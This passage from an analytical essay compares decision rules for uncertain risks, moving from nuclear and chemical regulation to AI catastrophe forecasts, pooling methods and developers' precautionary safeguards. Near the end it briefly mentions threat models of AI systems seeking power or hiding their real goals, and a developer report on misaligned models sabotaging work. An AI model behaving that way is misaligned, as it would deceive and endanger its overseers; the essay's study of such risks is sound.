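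The NRC adopted goals for a two-year trial in 1983 and invited comments on how to evaluate them, including whether to use the mean, the median or a value at a stated confidence level. Staff then compared a few past decisions with the goals. The decisions and goals mostly agreed, though according to the NRC's history this judgement depended partly on how one viewed the uncertainties. In March 1986 the advisory committee complained that officials still had no proper guidance on using such uncertain information in a decision.

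The final policy, issued that August, has two numerical objectives. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of death in an accident, or roughly 5 deaths per 10 million people a year, and no more than 0.1% to the cancer death risk of people living in the area. The NRC chose to compare mean estimates with these objectives, but warned that this "does not however resolve the need to quantify" and understand the important uncertainties. It wanted officials to consider both the range of uncertainty and the physical processes that caused it before deciding how much caution was warranted.

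Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, describes the goals as guidance on how far the NRC should go when it proposes safety improvements. They were never limits that could close a plant. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three does less damage when used for such guidance than when used to decide whether to license a particular reactor.

### A test at the 90th percentile

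In 1985, the NRC used plant-specific risk estimates in its decision to let the Indian Point plants keep operating, as Siu and colleagues recount. In 1998 it approved general guidance for such decisions, Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers owners who want to change something in their licence, such as how long a pump may be out of service. The NRC normally regards an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. It will consider increases of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year.

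According to NRC (1998), the staff drafting the guide considered requiring a plant to pass a second test at the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone. The 1986 policy already used means, and the staff had developed the guide's numbers for comparison with means.

There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that a second test, on the 90th percentile, would have helped. For a lognormal distribution with an uncertainty factor of 10, the 90th percentile is 2.3 times the mean, so the test would make the guideline about twice as strict. The NRC could have done that by lowering the guideline's number. If the factor is 100, the 90th percentile is only 0.7 times the mean, so any plant that passes on the mean would also pass the second test. The second test would therefore have no effect when uncertainty is greatest. It also would not cover accidents that the model leaves out.

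### How the width came back in

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which NRC staff know as NUREG-1855, calls for more than a comparison of means. It explains how to handle three kinds of uncertainty in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the modern form of Rasmussen's method.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about inputs such as the failure rate of a valve. Analysts give each input a distribution and calculate the mean of the result. They must treat identical parts as sharing the same unknown failure rate. Suppose a valve has a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000, with an uncertainty factor of 10, and an accident requires two such valves to fail. Squaring the mean gives 1 in a million, which is too low because if the true rate is high, it is high for both valves. The correct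 mean is about 7 in a million. This gap grows as the distribution of the failure rate widens.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about how the plant behaves, such as how long a pump seal survives without cooling. Experts may support rival models and have no good basis for weighting them. Analysts then run a sensitivity study, which repeats the calculation under each plausible alternative. If the plant meets the guideline under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, but if it fails under one, the staff must judge how credible that alternative is. This resembles decision-making with a set of probabilities, except that the staff choose which alternatives are plausible and don't have to act on the worst.

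Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out. Analysts leave out some things deliberately, such as a type of fire, and can make a rough or pessimistic estimate of the risk from these to find out whether they matter. They can't do that for an accident that no one has thought of. Lewis and colleagues had disagreed about such accidents. Some thought that unknown accidents would at most multiply the calculated risk by a small factor, while the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that analysts could ever be confident that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

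Owners whose results are too close to the guideline can refine the analysis, change their request, add safeguards or monitor the equipment more closely. As in the earlier examples, they can get more information or temporary protection, and both are reasonable responses to a wide interval even for someone who decides by the mean.

The NRC's main protection against unknown accidents is defence in depth, the use of several barriers that do not all depend on the same assumptions. Suppose two plants each have a calculated frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for a large release of radioactivity. The first has excellent systems to prevent core damage but no containment building. The second has a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and a containment that works nine times out of ten. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that analysts have missed something and the core-damage frequency in either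 plant is really 1 in 100 a year.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated release frequency | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Release frequency if analysts missed something | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean, including that possibility | 11 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

The second plant is more than five times as safe on average, although the published calculations would show no difference. Defence in depth is consistent with using the mean here, because it reduces the mean once analysts include the chance that they are wrong. But the 1% and the 1 in 100 are guesses, so the calculation cannot show how many barriers are enough.

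### Multiplying upper bounds for chemicals

To estimate the cancer risk from a chemical, analysts multiply its potency (how much each unit of dose raises the risk) by the dose people receive. The evidence on potency usually comes from animals that swallowed or inhaled far more of the chemical than people do. Under its 1986 guidelines, the EPA extrapolated from these results to low doses and used the upper 95% confidence limit on potency. It acknowledged that the true risk might be as low as zero.

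The dose was often an upper estimate too. At Superfund sites, which are hazardous waste sites in a federal cleanup programme, the EPA's 1989 guidance called for a "reasonable maximum exposure". Analysts used an upper limit on the chemical's average concentration, and assumed that a resident stayed for 30 years and drank 2 litres of local water a day. The guidance gave typical values of 9 years and 1.4 litres, so those two assumptions alone made the estimated risk 4.8 times as high as the typical values would. Other inputs, such as body weight, were averages.

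When inputs are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the result, but multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a value much higher than the result's 95th percentile, because the inputs are unlikely to all be that high at once. The table assumes independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile 5 times its median.

| Number of inputs | Product of their 95th percentiles (median result = 1) | Percentile it really represents | True 95th percentile | Product divided by the mean |
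|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95th | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 99th | 9.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 99.8th | 16 | 30 |
| 4 | 625 | 99.95th | 25 | 92 |

With four inputs, the supposed 95% bound has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low, and it is 25 times the true 95th percentile. The overestimate is smaller if the inputs tend to be high together, and it disappears if they always rise and fall in step. It also varies between chemicals. If each input's 95th percentile is only twice its median, as it might be for a well-studied chemical, the product is still at the 99.95th percentile but is just 11 times the mean.

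### How upper bounds distort priorities

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that relying on upper bounds can make people less safe. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, officials could correct for it by raising the threshold for action. But the exaggeration is greatest for the least understood chemicals, so upper bounds lead regulators to spend money on those instead of on the most dangerous ones.

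Suppose a well-studied chemical has a mean lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and a poorly studied one has a mean of 1 in 50,000. Each affects a million people, so the expected numbers of cancers are 100 and 20. Multiplying the means by the factors of 11 and 92 above gives upper-bound estimates of 1.1 in 1,000 and 1.8 in 1,000. An official who can remove only one chemical and chooses the one with the higher upper bound will remove the poorly studied one, preventing 20 expected cancers instead of 100. The same error could lead a manufacturer to replace a little-known chemical with a familiar one that is more dangerous.

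Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report expected risks and leave any margin of safety to the officials accountable for it. An official who receives only an upper bound can't tell how much caution it already includes, and may add more.

In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (1997), the economists Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins recalculated the risks at Superfund sites using mean values for inputs such as the length of exposure, the amount swallowed and the concentration of the chemical. The estimated risks fell, in some cases enough to change whether a site called for a clean-up under the EPA's thresholds. The agency generally requires action when the lifetime cancer risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. At a site with an estimated risk of 3 in 10,000 from drinking water, replacing only the assumed 30 years of exposure and 2 litres a day with typical values would lower the estimate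 to 0.6 in 10,000.

Such a result does not prove that the clean-up was a mistake, because the EPA chose its threshold knowing that staff would compare it with cautious estimates, and it might have chosen a lower one if they had used means. The stronger criticism is that cautious estimates can rank sites in the wrong order, because they exaggerate the risk more at some sites than at others, and no single threshold can correct for that.

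### The case for upper bounds

Some upper-bound inputs describe real people, such as residents who stay for 30 years when their neighbours leave after nine. Regulators who use the 30-year figure are choosing whom to protect rather than exaggerating what they don't know. But the upper-bound potency figure reflects uncertainty about the chemical itself, which applies to everyone exposed. When analysts multiply the two figures, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from protecting highly exposed people and how much from doubt about the chemical.

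Some people are also more sensitive than others. Laboratory animals of one strain, living in identical conditions, reveal little about such differences, so an upper confidence limit calculated from their tumours may be too low for some people. In 2005 the EPA told analysts who lacked specific data on early life to adjust the potency of chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. They were to multiply it by 10 for exposure before the age of two, and by 3 from then until 16.

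Estimates also omit some sources of risk. An assessment of drinking water may leave out vapour inhaled in the shower, and one that considers each chemical separately will miss any harm they do in combination. An upper bound on the known part of the risk provides some margin for the unknown part, but the size of that margin doesn't depend on how much was omitted. For a well-studied chemical the margin is very small, even if analysts have overlooked its main route into the body.

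The argument from incentives is stronger. Suppose the product in case B is a chemical, any harm would fall on the factory's neighbours, and the company could pay 0.3 units for a test that reveals whether the flaw exists. A regulator who uses the mean will approve the chemical without the 2-unit safety measure, because the 1% risk is below the 2% break-even point. The company then has no reason to test, since the only change a result could bring is a requirement to add the measure. A regulator who uses the upper end of the interval will require the measure unless the company proves there is no flaw. The company would then pay up to 1.8 units for the test, because it has a 90% chance of saving 2 units.

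| Rule | What the company does | Expected total of harm and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sells without testing | 1 unit |
| Upper bound, test available | Tests, and buys the measure if there is a flaw | 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 units |
| Upper bound, no test possible | Buys the measure | 2 units |

The upper-bound rule gives the best result if the company can investigate the risk, and otherwise the worst. A regulator with the power to order tests could get the same benefit while still deciding by the mean. For forty years the EPA's power to order tests was weak, because it first needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial. In 2016 Congress made testing orders easier to issue. For pesticides in food, a 1996 law adds a tenfold safety margin for children. The EPA can change that margin only if reliable data show that another is safe, which gives manufacturers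 a direct reason to produce the data.

### Where the mean is workable

The two systems have moved somewhat closer together. Since 1996, the EPA has had to publish an expected or central estimate of risk alongside the bounds when it sets drinking-water standards. Its 2001 guidance for Superfund allows analysts to calculate the distribution of risk across the exposed population and choose a high percentile, normally starting with the 95th. This avoids multiplying several high-end exposure inputs together, but under its 2005 cancer guidelines the agency still normally derives a chemical's potency from a statistical bound. In May 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies not to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant.

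The NRC kept mean values when it revised Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 2018. For new types of reactor, it has endorsed industry guidance in which the width of the uncertainty interval matters more. Designers compare mean results with a target, but use the 95th percentiles of frequency and dose to decide which accidents are significant enough to need special attention. Some of these rules may change, because another order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

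The mean worked reasonably well for existing reactors because analysts had good data for calculating it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates, and a plant keeps the same basic design for decades, so old records remain relevant. Analysts can also check their models independently against accident statistics and near misses. Commercial aircraft meet most of these conditions. Chemicals meet only some of them, since analysts can measure how much water people drink but rarely how a low dose affects the risk of cancer. A new type of reactor may have familiar pumps but no operating history as a whole.

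A technology that changes every few months and has no standard parts meets hardly any of these conditions. The final choice should still depend on its mean risk, but that mean will rest largely on judgement. Where data were inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using event and fault trees to find out how an accident might unfold, stating the limits of what was known, and not pressing analysts to quantify more than bounds.

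## How wide are the estimates for AI, and which single number represents them?

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate the risk of one from past accidents. The published probabilities are judgements, which researchers collect in surveys and forecasting tournaments or feed into models. Individual answers range from 0% to 100%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because studies word their questions differently and ask different people.

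### Surveys of AI researchers

One of the largest surveys, in October 2023, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

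A safety measure that breaks even at a risk of 10% would be worth buying if the risk were that mean, but not if it were that median. The question also had no deadline, so 5% could mean a tiny risk each year for centuries or a larger one in the next decade. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon, and in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 figures.

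Other groups give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that critics of the idea were unlikely to attend. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience averaged 50.5% on an adapted version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the high average, including a self-selected audience, the changed question and two years of progress in AI.

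The format of the answer can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in per cent and 1 in 15 million when they used the form "1 in X". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a forum post about the wording of the institute's surveys, puts the difference at a factor of 750,000. Many respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind.

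### The current expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the headline forecasts and the median forecast of four leading language models. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

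| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, headline forecast | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The risk in the rapid scenario is more than twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 or 2100.

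The median expert's forecast doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from uncertainty within individual experts and half from disagreement between them. The spread of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

The panel also expects more evidence to arrive. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the median expert sees an even chance that it comes by 2035. Estimates of the larger catastrophe would probably change a good deal after such an event, so they are not very resilient.

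### A 250-fold disagreement

In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the results for human extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Another commenter on the survey of safety leaders pooled the experts and superforecasters, leaving out seven people, and calculated 5th and 95th percentiles of about one in a million and 37%.

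Few participants changed their minds, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid for successful persuasion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the institute's next attempt, in which a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The median concerned participant gave 25%, which is 250 times as high.

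By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had shrunk by a fifth in percentage points, but the higher figure was still 167 times the lower. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. So exchanging arguments narrowed the gap very little, at least over a few months.

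### How the forecasters have done so far

Some of the tournament's short-term questions have resolved, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
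| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These four outcomes should multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps three or four. Bayes' theorem would give a factor of about 65 if each outcome were separate evidence, but they are far from independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders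 were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so it gives little reason to think the people with the higher estimates are right. Someone can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about how dangerous it will be. The current panel's median risk estimates for 2050 are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For a forecaster who agrees with those medians, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% moves the overall risk from 1.8% to 3.4%. This nearly doubles the estimate, but the change is small compared with a 250-fold disagreement.

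Forecasters respond to this kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. The disagreement about speed may therefore shrink as more evidence arrives, but there has been much less evidence to test the disagreement about danger.

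### Two averages of the same numbers

Suppose an official has only the two opening figures from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1% and 25%, and wants a single number. The ordinary average is 12.6%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), gives 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.018, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%. A safety measure that breaks even at a risk of 2% is therefore worth buying if the official uses the ordinary average, but not if the official uses the geometric mean.

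The rules also react differently when one side becomes more extreme.

| | 0.1% and 25% | 1 in a million and 25% | 0.1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 12.6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | 0.06% | 3.1% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if the sceptics say one in a million instead of one in a thousand, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 30. If one person says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other estimates are.

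The ordinary average treats the two figures as rival hypotheses, each with a 50% chance of being right. The mean in case B, where the product may have a hidden flaw, is this kind of average. The geometric mean treats the figures as two noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors about equally large on a logarithmic scale, and takes the midpoint on that scale.

Supporters of the geometric mean like that it gives the same result whether the official pools the figures before or after news arrives. If everyone learns something that triples the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of those odds triples too. With the ordinary average, pooling first gives 30% and pooling afterwards gives 25%. But this mismatch arises only because the official kept the weights equal. The concerned group thought such news more likely, so its weight should rise from 50% to 60%. Pooling afterwards then also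 gives 30%.

Case B shows the danger of using the geometric mean for a decision. One of its two possible risks is zero, so the geometric mean of the odds is also zero, and a developer who used it would give up nothing to avoid an expected loss of 1 unit. The method may be good for guessing what one well-informed forecaster would say, but it isn't a way to average over different accounts of how a hazard works.

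The disagreement about AI looks more like the second kind of problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a follow-up study traced many of the tournament's disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, the ordinary average is the better guide to action, but the weights need not be equal. An official who gives the concerned group a weight of 8% and the sceptics 92% gets a risk of 2.1%, which is enough to justify the measure, so an official who rejects it has to be very confident that the sceptics are right.

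Some evidence supports a third rule, the median. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Those questions concerned outcomes such as test scores and the price of hydrogen, where errors in both directions eventually show up. They provide little evidence about how to pool estimates of a rare disaster, and when forecasters split into two camps, the median depends on which camp has more participants.

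### When a low median matters

In an essay written for a prize on AI forecasting, the author makes a more elaborate case for a low number, arguing that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several factors of ten. The essay divides catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. For example, it must be hard to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and systems that seek power must gain enough to disempower humanity. The author collected probabilities for each step from 42 people online, a third of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

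Multiplying typical answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which took every step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the six. Just over half of the results were below 3%, about 5% were 50% or higher, and the geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%. A single low answer can make the product small, and a high answer at another step cannot offset it because no probability can exceed 100%. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

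The arithmetic mean of the same simulations is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. The two numbers suit different purposes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 44%. The median is then 1% and the mean is 9.6%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, the mean gives an expected loss of 9.6 units, which justifies a measure that removes the risk at a cost of 5. Using the median instead would put the loss at 1 unit, and the measure would be rejected.

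An official who must decide today should buy the measure despite the low median, because it saves 4.6 units on average. If research can first show which world we are in, the official can buy the measure only in the dangerous one. The expected cost is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units instead of 5, so the research is worth up to 3.2 units. The low median matters in this case, because there is an 80% chance that the research will show the measure is unnecessary. The essay's main recommendation was to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and the distribution supports that better than it supports acting on 1.6%.

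The simulation also assumes that the steps are independent, which lowers both figures. If one respondent gives each of the six steps a 50% chance and another gives each 90%, their overall risks are 1.6% and 53%, which average 27%. If every step instead takes its probability from either respondent at random, the mean risk is 0.7⁶, or 12%. Random draws can combine one respondent's optimism about some steps with the other's pessimism about the rest, whereas people who worry about one step often worry about the others too. The same problem arose with the two valves in the nuclear regulators' guidance, which shared an unknown failure rate.

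After a commenter raised this, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers and got an arithmetic mean of about 17%, compared with 9.6% from the mixture, and a geometric mean of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Some of the difference may come from unanswered questions. The list of steps is also an assumption, because it describes only one route to catastrophe. A low probability at one step lowers the probability of that route but not of any others, and an analyst can always lower the result by splitting a step into two uncertain ones.

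### Intervals built from parts

Engineers who assess reactors also multiply probabilities along a chain of events, but they have data for many of the links. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, takes a similar approach to AI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The result is an expected annual loss in dollars, not the probability of a catastrophe.

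Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI improved in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They considered what attackers could do with an AI system that had solved progressively harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. Each simulation took all its inputs from the same expert, so one expert's pessimistic estimates of several factors could stay together. This avoids mixing different experts' estimates, which lowered the mean in the six-step model.

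In almost every scenario, the uncertainty grew as AI became more capable. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the mean was above the 75th percentile, so a minority of possibilities accounted for much of the expected damage. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and knowing any one of them precisely would not have narrowed the range much.

The results depended heavily on whether human experts or language models supplied the estimates. For ransomware, the experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language models did, in places more than ten times as large, and their ranges had heavier tails. In two other scenarios, the language models' inputs implied that existing AI would reduce the damage. This was partly because the models predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because they replaced the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges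 with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They offer the models for comparing scenarios and pinpointing where experts disagree. They acknowledge that the damage from an attack probably has a heavy tail, and that rare, enormous losses are hard to judge by giving a range around an average, as their experts did. The curve they fitted to damage also has a fixed upper limit. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and telling officials the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. The models leave out wholly new kinds of attack, which would make the estimates too low, and most of how defenders would respond, which would make them too high.

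### How to get a very narrow interval

Building an estimate from parts can also make it look far more certain than it is. A preprint from June 2026 puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The top of that interval is less than 1.3 times the bottom, although the model's input probabilities came from a literature in which experts disagree by factors of ten or more.

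The model has six threats, such as AI systems that seek power or that hide their real goals. Each threat has a starting probability, typically between 5% and 30%, and up to three barriers that each fail between 30% and 80% of the time. The simulation draws each number independently, multiplies the numbers for each threat and adds the six results. In most runs, some draws are high and others low, so they largely cancel out. If the six threats contribute about equally to the total, its relative error is only about 40% of the relative error for each threat.

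Real errors would not cancel like this, because someone who has underestimated one threat has probably underestimated the others too. Three of the paths also have the same barrier, techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and if those techniques fail against one threat, they may well fail against all three. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives a risk of 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%. Both are well outside the supposed 90% interval.

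Even the wider range accounts only for uncertainty about the inputs, given one list of threats and barriers. The preprint notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because its inputs came from such estimates.

Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a similarly narrow range of answers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among the AI researchers. Kauk does not treat the models as independent judges, because they learned from much of the same text, including earlier surveys. Asking more models would therefore make the average more precise but no more likely to be right.

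### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these probabilities. They argue that the three ways to justify a forecast to someone who doubts it all fail for extinction from AI. A forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. A forecaster can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they think a government has to justify its policies to the people those policies harm, such as those who would lose access to open AI models, and that a guess is not an adequate reason.

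They argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events, so a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference under a common scoring rule, which penalises forecasters based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

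That result assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the choice of questions hides the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, and the number falls to roughly 1,000 if all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%. Testing people on rare events is therefore feasible. The remaining difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor put first, is that skill at predicting events such as dam failures may not carry over to AI.

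They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will be powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. That conclusion is not quite right, because the best report under this rule is the mean of the forecaster's second-order distribution. Reporting that mean does not inflate the estimate, even if it is far above the median.

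The main reply to their argument is that declining to estimate a risk still implies a judgement about it. A government that rejects a safety measure because of its cost acts as though the risk were below the break-even point. Leaving out the number makes this judgement harder to see and criticise.

The reply also has limits. A government that turns down a measure shows at most that it puts the risk below the measure's break-even point, and it may have had other reasons, such as a principle that it should not restrict people on the basis of speculation. Some decisions also don't need a precise figure. A measure that breaks even at a risk of 0.01% is worth adopting on either the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% or the concerned group's 25%, and one that breaks even at 40% is not worth adopting on either. The choice of estimate determines whether to adopt a measure only when the break-even point lies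 between 0.1% and 25%. A government that refuses to choose an estimate will usually keep its existing policy, which for a new technology often means acting on the sceptics' figure without having examined it.

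## Do AI developers and governments act on the mean, the upper bound or neither?

AI developers seldom quantify the risk of catastrophe before they release a model. They mostly test whether the model has dangerous abilities and choose safeguards accordingly. When the tests are inconclusive, they have to decide how to treat the remaining uncertainty, and their choices sometimes fit more than one decision rule.

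### Safeguards against a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's policy requires them for any model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but it "could not rule out the need" for the protections because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests.

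OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs on its own. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without safeguards against this risk. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason.

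Both companies seem to have acted on the upper end of what they thought possible, but a developer who goes by the mean could have made the same decision. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold brings an expected loss of 10 units, and safeguards costing 0.5 units would prevent 80% of it. The safeguards would save 8 units in that case, so they break even when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.5/8, or about 6%. If a developer put that chance at 1% but could not rule out a crossing, it would add the safeguards only if it went by the upper bound.

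Anthropic's safeguards had fairly small drawbacks and were easy to reverse. They rely mainly on classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous information. The classifiers also block some legitimate requests and need moderate extra computing. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. It also wanted to start early to improve them through use. Expected-value reasoning supports temporary protection of this kind while an investigation continues.

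The phrase "could not rule out" can describe very different probabilities. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and the tests never clear a dangerous one. If the tests clear 90% of harmless models, a model they fail to clear has a 53% chance of being dangerous. If they clear only 20% of harmless models, the chance is 12%, barely above the 10% before testing. Outsiders could tell these situations apart if a company reported how often its tests clear harmless models. Anthropic's tests could rule out at least some level of danger, since the company determined that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

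### A low estimate and a wide interval

Anthropic also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would act in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic chose the more cautious label even though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

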